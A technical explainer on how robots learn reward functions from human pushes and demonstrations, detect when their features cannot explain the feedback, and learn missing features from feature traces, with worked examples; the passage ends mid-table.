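# Teaching a Robot New Reward Features When It Cannot Explain Human Feedback

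## How robots learn rewards from people, and why their features run out

In reward learning, a robot works out from what people do how it should carry out a task. Designers rely on this method because people want different things from the same robot, and few of them could write down a rule for scoring its behavior. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) describes a typical case. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person who sees that it might spill pushes the arm aside. The arm moves easily, but learning the right thing from the push is harder. The robot scores its movements on a fixed list of quantities, such as the cup's height above the table, and the list does not include distance from the laptop.

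### The reward, and what people's behaviour says about it

A state is a description of the scene at one instant: the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup, the laptop and the person. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states between start and goal. A feature is a function that maps a state to a number, for instance how far the cup is tilting. Adding up a feature over all the states of a trajectory gives its total, and Φ(τ) stands for the list of these totals. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of them:

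R(τ) = θ·Φ(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …

The numbers θ are the reward weights. A negative weight on height makes low paths score better, and a weight of zero makes height irrelevant. A planner searches for the trajectory with the highest score, and the arm follows it. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that much early work wrote the reward this way, with features picked by hand. The robot's features make up its feature space, and every preference it can represent is some setting of θ over those features.

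The person knows what she wants and the robot does not, so the robot treats her behaviour as evidence about θ. She can give a demonstration, a full example of the task, by guiding the arm from start to goal. Or she can wait until the robot goes wrong and give a correction, such as a push. To draw conclusions from either one, the robot needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual choice is the noisily rational model:

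P(τ) ∝ exp(β R(τ))

People are exponentially more likely to choose trajectories with higher reward, but they sometimes choose a worse one. The parameter β sets how strongly they favor the better one. Suppose two trajectories differ in reward by 1. At β = 0, a person picks either with equal probability. At β = 1, she picks the better one about 73% of the time, and at β = 5, more than 99%.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) treats β as confidence, meaning how well the robot's features explain the person's input, rather than as a measure of the person's skill. To a robot with no laptop feature, someone who steers carefully around a laptop looks erratic, so a low β fits her behaviour as well as it fits a clumsy person's. Most methods fix β in advance, but a robot can also infer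 it from the input.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, but many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every weight is zero, for example, all trajectories are equally good, so any demonstration counts as optimal. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng proposed that the learner should match the demonstrator's average feature totals, but many different ways of behaving give the same totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolved this ambiguity by choosing, among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match those totals, the one with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond the match. For tasks without random outcomes, that distribution is the exponential formula above with β fixed at 1. The learner then adjusts θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The direction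 of each adjustment is the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals that the current weights predict, so learning stops when the two are equal.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On trips they had not used for training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The 22 counts do not capture why a driver might avoid a street when school lets out.

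### Learning from a push

When a person pushes a robot during a task, the robot has seconds to use that information. The most common controllers ignore it. Under impedance control, the arm yields like a spring and returns to its planned path once the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that this throws away information, since people push robots for a reason. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe the method for learning from pushes in detail in *Physical Interaction as Communication*.

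A push touches one point of the path, so the robot first extends it to a whole trajectory, bending the rest of the path smoothly to follow while the start and goal stay put. Call the planned trajectory τ_R and the bent one τ_H. The method assumes that the person would have preferred τ_H. It then looks for new weights θ′ that raise the score of τ_H relative to τ_R without straying far from the present weights θ, that is, weights that maximise

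θ′·(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ_R)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2α

where α sets how far one push may move them. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

θ′ = θ + α (Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ_R))

Each weight changes in the same direction that the push changed its feature's total. The update has a minus sign if it is written in terms of costs, where lower is better. This rule closely resembles the maximum entropy rule, with the bent trajectory in place of the demonstration and the planned trajectory in place of the model's prediction. The robot then plans again with the new weights and continues.

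For example, suppose a robot carrying a cup has two features, path length and height above the table, with weights θ = (−1, 0), so it prefers short paths and ignores height. Its planned path totals 1.0 for length and 3.0 for height. A person who wants the cup nearer the table presses the arm down, and the bent path totals 1.1 and 2.2, a change of (+0.1, −0.8). With α = 0.5, the rule changes the weights to (−0.95, −0.4). Under the old weights, the planned path scored −1.0 and the bent path −1.1. Under the new weights, the planned path scores −2.15 and the bent path −1.93, so the robot keeps the cup low for the rest of the task without further pushing.

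The length weight also moved slightly, although the person had no opinion about length. Such accidents are common because it is hard to push a jointed arm so that only one feature changes. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a stricter rule that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In simulation, a noisy person had to intervene at 5.24 time steps on average under the full rule and at 3.56 under the stricter one. In a study with twelve human participants, the robot learned better weights under the stricter rule when both the cup's angle and its height were wrong. When only the height was wrong, the robot kept the angle correct under the stricter rule but learned the height less accurately.

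In a study with ten people, participants used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned than when it only yielded under impedance control. They rated the learning robot's understanding of their wishes at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the other, but did not find it more predictable. In one task, the robot had to keep a cup away from a laptop. The researchers had already given it a laptop feature, so it only had to learn how much weight to give that feature. Losey and colleagues state that they assume the robot knows the relevant features.

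### A push for the laptop's sake

Without the laptop feature, the robot is back to two features, again with θ = (−1, 0) and a planned path straight over the laptop. This time the person pushes the arm sideways, so it swings out around the laptop and, incidentally, sinks a little. The length total rises from 1.0 to 1.3 and the height total falls from 3.0 to 2.6. The distance from the laptop changes most, but the robot has no feature for it. The update gives θ′ = (−0.85, −0.2).

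| Path | Length | Height | Score before the push | Score after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, over the laptop | 1.0 | 3.0 | −1.00 | −1.45 |
| Pushed, around the laptop | 1.3 | 2.6 | −1.30 | −1.63 |
| Over the laptop, but lower | 1.05 | 2.6 | −1.05 | −1.41 |

The robot now prefers to carry the coffee over the laptop at a lower height. The stricter rule does no better. Height changed more than length, so the rule attributes all of the person's feedback to height, which the person never had in mind.

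This happens with real arms too. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot because it is too close to her body. The robot has no feature for that, but the push moves the arm nearer the table, so it learns to stay near the table. In an example from the 2020 paper, the person pushes to keep a mug upright, but the robot's only feature is distance to the table. The weight on that distance takes on values with no basis in what she wanted, and the arm oscillates. The 2018 study also recorded single pushes from twelve people, and even pushes that concerned a feature the robot lacked changed its known features by a non-negligible amount. A robot that learns from every push will therefore nearly always update its weights, even when the push concerned something else.

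Robot learning researchers call it state misspecification when no reward the robot can represent matches what the person wants, here because a feature is missing. Tracking uncertainty about the weights θ does not solve this, because the robot still has to divide all of its belief among settings it can represent. One setting can end up more probable than the rest even if every one of them predicts the push badly. Bobu and colleagues noted in 2018 that such methods compare hypotheses without checking whether any of them is correct.

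### Why the list is short, and why a longer one does not settle it

Designers could add more features, but they hold back because a push provides little information. Each push gives one change in the feature totals, which the robot has to turn into new weights during the task. In the study by Losey and colleagues, the task lasted fifteen seconds. A few pushes are enough to set two or three weights, but with two hundred, many combinations would explain the same push, and the robot would have little basis for choosing among them. Named features also carry over to new surroundings, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to the next.

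Ziebart and colleagues point out, however, that in their method the bound on the error in the feature averages grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Long feature lists are therefore practical for anyone with data from thousands of taxi trips, but a person teaching a robot in her kitchen will not provide thousands of examples.

The more radical alternative is to drop the feature list and train a neural network to compute the reward from the raw state, as deep IRL does. In principle, such a network can represent a dislike of cups above laptops without anyone naming it as a feature. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) object in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a review of more than 100 papers, that people would have to provide a massive amount of varied data for the network to learn a reward that holds up across situations. With less data, the network may rely on details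 that happened to be present in the demonstrations but are irrelevant elsewhere.

So designers write short lists of features, and the lists have gaps. A designer cannot know which of a stranger's possessions are fragile or which corner of the table she keeps for her papers, and Bobu and colleagues in 2021 call an exhaustive list impossible for real tasks. The 2020 paper extends the point to richer models, including learned ones, any of which can fail to capture the reason behind some human action. It adds that the more a robot's feature space can express, the more easily some wrong setting of the weights will fit any single push, and the more input the robot needs before it can detect that something is missing. This follows from the mathematics, and it seems to me underrated in arguments for bigger models.

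### What a robot can do with a push it cannot explain

The robot can fit its reward to the push whether or not its features explain the push, as the plain update does. This works when its list of features includes the one the person cares about. When the list lacks that feature, the robot learns the wrong thing, and the person has to push again to undo that as well as to fix the original problem.

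The robot can discount the push. Bobu and colleagues (2020) multiply the update by the probability that the known features explain the correction, so the robot learns fully from a well-explained push and hardly at all from one those features don't explain. The weight on height barely changes, which keeps the robot from learning something false but also from learning what the person wanted. It will carry the next cup over the laptop too, unless the person holds it off. The robot might at least stop and ask, as they suggest for tasks that people and robots do together.

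The robot can instead take the push as a sign that a feature is missing and learn that feature. The person then has to provide more than a push. She can give full demonstrations or something aimed at the missing feature, such as the feature traces that Bobu and colleagues introduced in 2021, in which she moves the arm from above the laptop to a distance she is comfortable with. In their procedure, the robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to update that weight alone. In the running example, suppose the new feature measures closeness to the laptop and totals 2.0 on the planned path and 0.5 on the pushed one. Its weight becomes 0.5 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −0.75, while length and height keep their weights of −1 and 0. The path around the laptop now scores −1.68, the planned path −2.50, and the low path over the keyboard, which scored highest before, now scores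 lowest at −2.55.

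## Detecting that no known feature explains the input

A robot can ask for a new feature only if it notices that its current features do not explain what the person did. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues proposed a way to notice this, but only for pushes. They observed that a push made for a reason the robot's features do not capture looks like a poor way of achieving anything those features describe. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues generalized the idea into a method that also covers full demonstrations. The method uses β, which they interpreted as confidence in the robot's features and called situational confidence.

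### Believing in weights and confidence together

The noisily rational model contains two unknowns, the weights θ and the confidence β. The 2020 method infers both by keeping a joint belief b(θ, β), which holds one probability for every pairing of a set of weights with a level of confidence. When the person does something, the robot multiplies each of these probabilities by the chance of that behaviour if the pairing were true. It then rescales them so that they add up to 1:

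b′(θ, β) ∝ P(input | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

A pairing with a high β puts nearly all its probability on the trajectories that score best under θ, so the robot's belief in it rises if the person picks one of them and falls almost to zero if she does not. A pairing with β = 0 gives every trajectory the same probability, whatever θ is. If the features can express what the person wants, some pairing with a high β predicts her choice, and the belief concentrates there. If they cannot, pairings with a high β tend to predict her choice badly, whatever their θ, and the belief shifts towards low β.

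A low β under every θ therefore indicates misspecification. For each θ, the robot finds the most probable β, and it flags misspecification if all of these values fall below a threshold ε.

Bobu and colleagues keep θ at length 1 because doubling every weight and halving β gives exactly the same predictions, so β would be meaningless if the weights could grow freely. At β = 0, all weights predict the input equally well, so the input does not change the robot's belief about the weights. A robot that plans by averaging over this belief therefore ignores input it cannot explain, without separate instruction.

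### A worked example with four trajectories

Suppose a robot has one feature, the cup's height, and can choose among four trajectories on which that feature totals 0, 1, 2 and 3. θ has length 1, so it is either +1 (high is good) or −1 (low is good). Let β be 0, 1 or 3, with all six pairings of θ and β equally likely at first. The person picks the trajectory with value 1 because it is the only one that stays clear of her laptop, a reason the robot cannot represent.

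For θ = +1 and β = 1, the probability of her choice is e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e² + e³) = 2.72 / 31.19 = 0.087. The other pairings work the same way:

| | θ = +1 | θ = −1 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| β = 1 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.324 |
| β = 3 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.050 |

The row totals add up to 0.874. Dividing each total by this sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.57 for β = 0, 0.37 for β = 1 and 0.06 for β = 3. If she makes the same choice four times, each entry is raised to the fourth power and the posterior becomes 0.71, 0.29 and 0.0005.

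The robot's belief about θ hardly changes in the meantime. It gives θ = −1, meaning that she likes low cups, a probability of 61% after one choice and 64% after four. If she keeps making the same choice, the probability falls to 57% after twenty, because the robot increasingly believes that β = 0, in which case her choices carry no information about θ. A robot with β fixed at 1 would give θ = −1 a probability of 73% after the first choice and 98% after the fourth.

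If she instead picks the trajectory with value 3 just once, the posterior on β is 0.24, 0.32 and 0.45, so β = 3 is the most likely value, and θ = +1 has a probability of 87%. This is correct if she wants the cup held high. But the robot would conclude the same thing if she chose that path to avoid her laptop and it happened to be the highest one.

### Making it fast enough for a push

Most of the work is in the rescaling step. To know how probable a demonstration is, the robot has to compare it with every other trajectory the person could have given, and a jointed arm has infinitely many. Because the robot can study demonstrations afterwards, Bobu and colleagues used a sample of 1,500 trajectories. They generated it by drawing random weights and having a planner find the best path for each draw, a method they admit has no theoretical justification. They also put the weights on a grid. With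 three features, each given a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1 before scaling to length 1, there are 19 distinct sets of weights. β could take nine values between 0.01 and 100.

A push leaves no time for this, because the robot should have a new plan while the person's hand is still on the arm. For pushes they estimate β first, without reference to θ. They assume that the person decides which feature totals she wants and then looks for a push that produces them. The robot computes the gentlest push u* that would have produced the same totals and compares it with the actual push u:

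β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which a push can act (seven on the robot arm, one per joint), and λ measures how much the person minds effort. If the person wasted little effort, β̂ is high.

In a simplified version of the running example, the push is a plain force in three directions and λ = 1. The person shoves the arm sideways around the laptop with a force of 4 and incidentally presses it down with a force of 1. This is a wasteful way to lower the cup, since pressing straight down with a force of 1 would have lowered it just as much. So ‖u‖² is 17, ‖u*‖² is 1, and β̂ is 3/32, or about 0.09. Someone who wants to lower the cup might press down with a force of 2 and incidentally push sideways with a force of 0.5. Then ‖u‖² is 4.25, ‖u*‖² is 4, and β̂ is 6.

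The size of β̂ means little by itself, so the robot needs a scale to read it on. Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, which let them sort the pushes into those the robot's features could explain and those they could not. They fitted a distribution of β̂ to each group. For a new push, Bayes' rule then gives p, the probability that the known features explain it, starting from even odds. Because people tend to change several features by accident, the robot does this separately for each feature, so the computation grows only in proportion to their number. (Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, later put a separate β for each feature into the model of the person itself.)

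Writing ΔΦ for the change in feature totals, Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ_R), the update is the familiar one with an extra factor w between 0 and 1:

θ′ = θ + α · w · ΔΦ

w = p·e^(θ′·ΔΦ) / ( p·e^(θ′·ΔΦ) + (1 − p)·N(ΔΦ) )

The factor compares two explanations of the push. Either the person wanted the change in features, or the change is random scatter around the robot's planned path, with a probability given by the bell curve N. When p is 1, w is 1 and the robot learns as usual, and when p is 0, it learns nothing. Since θ′ appears on both sides of the equation, the robot has to solve for it numerically.

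In the laptop example, if w is 0.1, the weights on length and height move from (−1, 0) to (−0.985, −0.02) instead of (−0.85, −0.2), and the original path over the laptop still scores best.

In practice the planner takes longer than the target of one sixtieth of a second, so the arm does not register new forces until planning finishes. The person feels the arm change course and lets go.

### What twelve people's demonstrations showed

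Bobu and colleagues ran demonstration experiments in four situations. Twelve people guided a seven-jointed robot arm holding a cup of coffee across a laptop, from the upper shelf of a cupboard to just above a table. The robot had three features: efficiency (the sum of squared speeds), distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. The researchers told people what to care about, and later ran the inference on single demonstrations and on all twelve together.

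When people had to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. β peaked at 100, the highest value on the grid, for one selected demonstration, but at around 1 for all twelve together, because two people had come too close to the laptop.

When people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot's belief spread over all 19 sets of weights at the lowest values of β. Adding more demonstrations shifted the belief further toward low β, as intended.

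The researchers then gave the same instruction from a different starting position, and the method did less well. Some people's paths around their bodies also happened to stay well away from the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Others took the shortest path past their bodies and ignored the laptop, which gave low confidence. With all twelve combined, confidence was low overall but slightly higher for the laptop.

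The last instruction was to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, but the feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration would lower the cup to the tabletop at once and then slide it along. Most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot could not settle on the right weights from one such demonstration, although it could from twelve. The mismatch arose because the designers' formula for "close to the table" differed from the ordinary meaning, not because people were clumsy, and the robot treated the difference as noise.

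Single demonstrations gave the predicted results in two of the four situations. More data helped in the other two but did not fully eliminate the confusion between body and laptop.

### What happened with pushes

The calibration used single pushes that Bobu and colleagues had recorded from twelve people in 2018. Each person deliberately adjusted the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person. The researchers ran the estimate several times, giving the robot a different subset of features each time, so the same push was explainable in some runs but not in others. β̂ was significantly higher on average for explainable pushes (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017), though their values varied widely. Pushes about missing features gave values close to 0.

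The main test was a live study with twelve participants, ten of whom had technical backgrounds and none of whom had experience with that robot. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each participant did all four tasks with both the plain update and the confidence-weighted one, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed participants the robot's faulty path and then the path to teach, so that everyone taught the same thing. After a practice round, the researchers recorded two rounds.

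The researchers measured regret, the gap in feature totals between the desired path and the one the robot took. They also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, which is longer when a robot learns something and then unlearns it. In the two tasks with a missing feature, both measures were significantly lower with confidence weighting (p = 0.001 for regret, p = 0.0025 for distance). In the two tasks where the robot had the feature, neither differed significantly (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.1584). In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with confidence weighting (p = 0.0046), including less need to undo their own corrections. They did not rate the robot better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

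Those ratings fit the design, since neither robot could learn the missing preference and the weighted one only avoided learning something else. The comparison also favoured the method in one respect, because the researchers had calibrated it on the same arm with the same kinds of correction. A robot in a stranger's kitchen would not have that advantage. The study found no difference on the explainable tasks, but with only twelve participants it could have missed a small loss there.

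### Noise, accident and the threshold

A low β fits a clumsy person as well as a careful one whose reason is not on the list, so the robot can mistake one for the other. In the example with four trajectories, suppose a noisy person with β = 1 wants high cups. She picks the trajectories with values 3, 2, 1 and 0 on 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% of occasions. If she picks value 1 or 2, β = 0 fits best under both weights, and a robot with its threshold at 0.5 raises the flag, which gives a false alarm about one time in three. Now suppose a second person's reason has nothing to do with height, and she is equally likely to pick any of the four. The table gives the chance of a flag for each person.

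| Person | One choice, ε = 0.5 | Four choices, ε = 0.5 | Four choices, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants high cups, chooses noisily | 32% | 17% | 83% |
| Wants something the feature cannot express | 50% | 73% | 99% |

One choice barely separates the two people, but four choices separate them much better. A higher threshold catches nearly everyone with an unlisted reason, but it also flags most of the noisy choosers. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting ε with a few simulated trajectories. For pushes, the width of the bell curve N also needs setting, because the robot always learns in full if the curve is far too wide or far too narrow. The researchers write that they cannot yet automate this calibration.

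The choice of threshold matters more once the flag triggers teaching. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot estimates β̂ from a push and, if β̂ is below ε, asks the person to teach it a new feature. A false alarm wastes the person's effort on teaching a feature the robot already has, and a missed alarm causes the robot to learn the wrong weight.

A gentle push about a missing feature can go undetected because the formula for β̂ measures wasted effort in absolute terms. A sideways push a tenth as hard as the one in the running example wastes a hundredth as much effort and gets a β̂ of about 9, higher than the downward press, so the robot can treat it as well explained. Such a push changes the path only a little, so the robot learns only a small wrong lesson, but it doesn't ask about the missing feature.

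Richer feature spaces have the opposite problem, because some feature nearly always fits the input. In the example, a person with an unlisted reason chooses one of the two extreme trajectories half the time, and the robot then confidently explains the choice with the feature it knows. If the robot has five unrelated features instead of one, the chance that the person's choice is extreme on at least one of them is 97%. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. They describe the robot as "confusing misspecification for slight noise", and it then needs more input, which must also be varied.

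They list other limits too. The method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, which was the problem with the table demonstrations. The experiments cover one simple kind of task with only a few features, and the grid used for demonstrations would not scale to complex tasks.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) avoids some of the ambiguity by having the person move an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so any change in a feature must come from that object. The method applies only to preferences about objects.

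### When the robot lacks the whole goal

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick or keyboard while the robot guesses her goal and adds its own motion to hers. The robot usually picks its guess from a fixed list of goals. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when she wants something not on the list. A robot that keeps assisting anyway will pull the arm towards the wrong place, and it will do so again the next time.

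Each goal in their system is a complete cost function, where lower is better. It might be the distance to a spot on the table, or a neural network that scores pouring motions. For every goal the robot asks how much of the person's movement would be wasted if that were her aim. The waste is the cost of her movement so far, plus the cheapest way to finish from where she is, minus the cheapest way to do the whole task from the start. The confidence in that goal is

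β̂ = t·k / (2(c + waste))

where t is the number of time steps so far, k the number of dimensions of the robot's motion and c a constant that keeps the estimate finite. Waste piles up over time even for a good operator, and the t corrects for that. The robot takes the most likely goal and gives the person a share of control equal to 1/β̂, or all of it if β̂ is 1 or less. At β̂ = 4 she supplies a quarter of the motion. If β̂ is below a threshold for every goal, the robot concludes that her goal is missing and asks for demonstrations. It learns a new cost function from them by deep IRL and adds it to the list.

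Many systems instead use the robot's belief about which goal is right, and the 2021 paper explains why this fails. Suppose the person's movement has a probability of one in a million under the green goal and one in a billion under the purple one. Both goals explain the movement very poorly, but the robot's beliefs must add up to 1 across the listed goals, so the green goal gets 99.9%. When Zurek and colleagues replayed an ideal path to an unlisted goal, the belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, which would have left the person no control. The confidence estimates stayed low enough to leave her full control.

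Belief-based sharing is still in use. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) sets the robot's share of control by how spread out its belief over goals is, and uses the operator's gaze as extra evidence of the goal. It reports that this reduced object retrieval time by at least 61% and operator input by 60% compared with two other methods. Better evidence helps the robot choose among listed goals, but the objection still applies if the person wants an unlisted one.

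Zurek and colleagues first tested their method with an expert controlling a simulated arm in three tasks: moving to a listed goal, moving to an unlisted one, and pouring a cup at an unlisted place. They compared it with a standard blending method, which gives the robot more control as the arm nears the predicted goal. Both methods worked on the listed goal. In the other two tasks, the right path ran close to a listed goal, where the blending method gave the robot more control and the expert had to fight it. The confidence-based robot did not interfere, and after learning the new goals it assisted with them too.

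In a user study, eleven people, most with technical backgrounds, then steered the simulated arm with a keyboard because the pandemic ruled out a physical one. The researchers measured effort by key presses and error by the distance from a path they had shown beforehand. On the listed goal, the confidence-based robot required less effort (p < 0.0001) and produced less error (p = 0.0013) than unassisted control, and it was no worse than blending within a small margin. On the two unlisted tasks, before any learning, it required less effort (p = 0.0005) and produced less error (p = 0.005) than blending, and was practically the same as no assistance.

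Each participant then gave five demonstrations of each new task. For the simple unlisted goal, the learned assistance reduced effort but not error. For pouring, it strongly reduced effort (p < 0.0001) and made the motion smoother (p = 0.0054). Before the robot learned the new tasks, participants rated every method poorly on them, including the confidence-based one.

Blending scored well on smoothness in the pouring task, but it moved people to the wrong place, where they could not pour. Because the researchers scheduled the demonstrations, the study tested the learning and the handing back of control, but not whether the robot would ask for demonstrations at the right moment. Zurek and colleagues note that an extremely noisy operator with a listed goal might look like someone attempting a new one, the same confusion as in the four-trajectory example.

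A newer system, described in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), avoids the fixed list. A language model proposes likely goals, such as opening the oven, from a description of the scene and revises them as the task goes on. If the person's joystick input points away from the motion for every proposed goal, the robot returns full control to the person, and the language model takes the failure into account in its next proposals. In a study with twelve participants and a real arm, the system improved over repeated attempts at tasks it had no skills for, reaching 100% success by the third attempt. A competing system that was told the goal out loud succeeded about 67% of the time. Success and total time were similar to those for unaided steering, but participants spent less time using the joystick, and eleven of the twelve preferred the new system.

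Its test for a missing goal is weak, though. A goal passes as a possible explanation if the motion toward it is within 90 degrees of the person's input. If five goals lay in random directions, at least one would pass 97% of the time. The robot then helps once its belief in a goal exceeds 80%, and its beliefs again sum to 1 over the listed goals. Fu and colleagues limit the effect of mistakes by keeping the robot's share of the motion at a tenth, so the person can always override it.

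### Adding a goal and adding a feature

Zurek and colleagues' system adds each new goal to the existing ones, and the robot assumes that the person is pursuing one goal at a time. If she teaches it to pour at the sink, it can help her pour there. But it has not learned that cups should stay upright, so it will not keep them upright on the way to the table. A preference that applies to ten tasks may therefore need to be taught ten times. However, she only has to do the task, without working out which aspect of it the robot was missing, and a badly learned goal does not harm the others unless the robot mistakes one for another.

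The robot gives a new feature a weight and combines it with all the features it already has. On the grid from the demonstration experiments, three features gave 19 possible preferences. A fourth would raise that to 65, whereas adding a goal to a list of 19 would make only 20. The new feature can also affect every later task, including those in which it should have no weight, so an error in it can affect more tasks than an error in a goal.

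## Teaching a missing feature with feature traces

A low confidence estimate shows that the robot's features do not explain a push, but it does not identify the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and colleagues have the robot ask the person to teach it that feature. She moves the arm a few times, without having to name the feature or write a formula, and the robot trains a small neural network to rank the states in the order she passed through them.

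### From an unexplained push to a new weight

When the person pushes the arm, the robot records how far it strays from its planned path 100 times a second until she lets go. The robot computes the confidence β̂ from the first reading. If β̂ is below the threshold ε, the arm pauses and the robot asks for N feature traces, where the designers set N beforehand. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the longer version of the work, used ε = 0.1, which the researchers did not tune extensively.

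After training the new feature on the traces, the robot adds it with a weight of zero, so the lesson alone does not change its behavior. Teaching moved the arm, so the robot returns it to its previous position. It then uses the push it recorded to set the new feature's weight and replans the rest of the task.

The robot learns what closeness to the laptop is from the traces, then learns from the push that closeness is bad and roughly how bad. Someone who wanted the arm to hold a camera over her keyboard could give the same traces and then push the arm the other way.

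To set the weight, Bobu and colleagues use the stricter rule, which changes one weight per push, and assume that the push changed the new feature most. This is true in the running example, where the closeness total changes by 1.5 and the height total by only 0.4. But if the network learned the feature so badly that its total hardly changed between the two paths, the rule would pick height and repeat the original mistake.

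The published update has a minus sign that is correct when θ·Φ is a cost but wrong when it is a reward. Bobu and colleagues scored paths by cost in 2020 and kept the minus sign in their work on traces, where they call θ·Φ a reward. In the running example, the push gives closeness a weight of +0.75 in a cost, which is equivalent to −0.75 in a reward. Applying the minus sign to a reward would make the robot seek out the laptop, because the path over it would score 0.50 and the path around it −0.93.

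### What the person does

A feature trace is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ along which the feature never rises, so φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i comes before j. For the laptop feature, each trace starts with the cup directly above the middle of the laptop and ends at the distance the person is comfortable with. In the experiments, that distance was 30 cm, measured horizontally, so a cup high above the keyboard counted as over the laptop just as much as a low one. The person gives several traces, in different directions and from different heights.

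The person moves the robot differently to teach other features. To teach it to keep a cup upright, she starts with the cup upside down and turns it the right way up. To teach it to keep away from her body, she starts with the robot's hand right in front of her and moves it away. She moves it farther to the front than to the sides because she minds it more in front of her face.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* gives two reasons not to ask her to put a number on each state instead. The robot would need a very large set of numbers, and people are unreliable at quantifying their preferences. Most people would struggle to say whether a cup 12 cm from a laptop deserves a 6 or a 7, but they know that it is closer than a cup at 20 cm. One sweep of the arm puts dozens of states in order.

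### From traces to a function

The new feature φ is a neural network with two layers of 64 units. Its input is the raw state, such as the positions of the arm's joints and the objects on the table. In the 2021 paper its output lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means the feature is expressed as strongly as possible. The network starts with random parameters, so its output is initially unrelated to laptops.

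Training compares states two at a time. For two states s and s′, the probability that s has the higher feature value is

P(s > s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

This is the noisily rational model with β = 1 and two options, with the feature in place of the reward. Each pair also gets a label y. On their poster for the paper, Bobu and colleagues set y to 1 if s came earlier on the same trace and to 0.5 if the two states should have equal values. The model's probability for a label is P^y · (1 − P)^(1−y). Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and adding up over all pairs gives the loss, which training makes as small as possible:

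L = −Σ [ y log P(s > s′) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(s > s′)) ]

For an ordered pair, the loss reduces to −log P, which shrinks as φ(s) rises above φ(s′). For a pair with label 0.5, the loss is smallest when the two values are equal.

The second kind of pair is necessary because the ordered pairs compare states only within one trace. With ordered pairs alone, the network's values could fall from 1 to 0.6 on traces that go left and from 0.4 to 0 on traces that go right. The robot would then prefer to pass the laptop on the right. Bobu and colleagues assume that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. They therefore pair each start with every other start, and each end with every other end, as states with equal feature values.

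Ten traces of 39 states each yield 7,500 pairs of states. Each trace contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten contain 7,410. The ten starts form another 45 pairs, and so do the ten ends. The traces in the 2022 experiments were shorter, averaging 31 states, and ten traces of that length give 4,740 pairs.

These totals overstate how much the person has told the robot. If each state on a trace ranks above the next, all 741 orderings follow from the 38 between neighbours. Nine ties among the starts likewise imply all 45, and the same is true of the ends. The 7,500 pairs therefore follow from 398 independent comparisons, all from ten sweeps of an arm through a small part of the room. The extra pairs still help training, because comparing the two ends of a trace gives a much clearer signal than comparing states less than a centimetre apart.

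### What the scale does to the feature's shape

Because φ lies between 0 and 1, the values of two states can differ by at most 1, and P can never exceed e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. The loss on an ordered pair is 0.69 when the network gives both states the same value, and it falls only to 0.31 when the values differ by 1 in the correct order. A final loss near 0.31 is therefore not a sign that the network failed to learn the feature.

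The cap also affects the shape of what the robot learns. Training pushes the two values of a pair apart with a strength of 1 − P, which is 0.5 at the outset and still 0.27 at the cap. It keeps pulling on pairs that it has long since put in the right order, and the distant pairs pull hard enough to flatten the differences between neighbours. A trace of four states shows the effect, with the total loss over its six pairs:

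| Scale | Even slope | Cliff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0: loss 2.76 | 1, 1, 0, 0: loss 2.64 |
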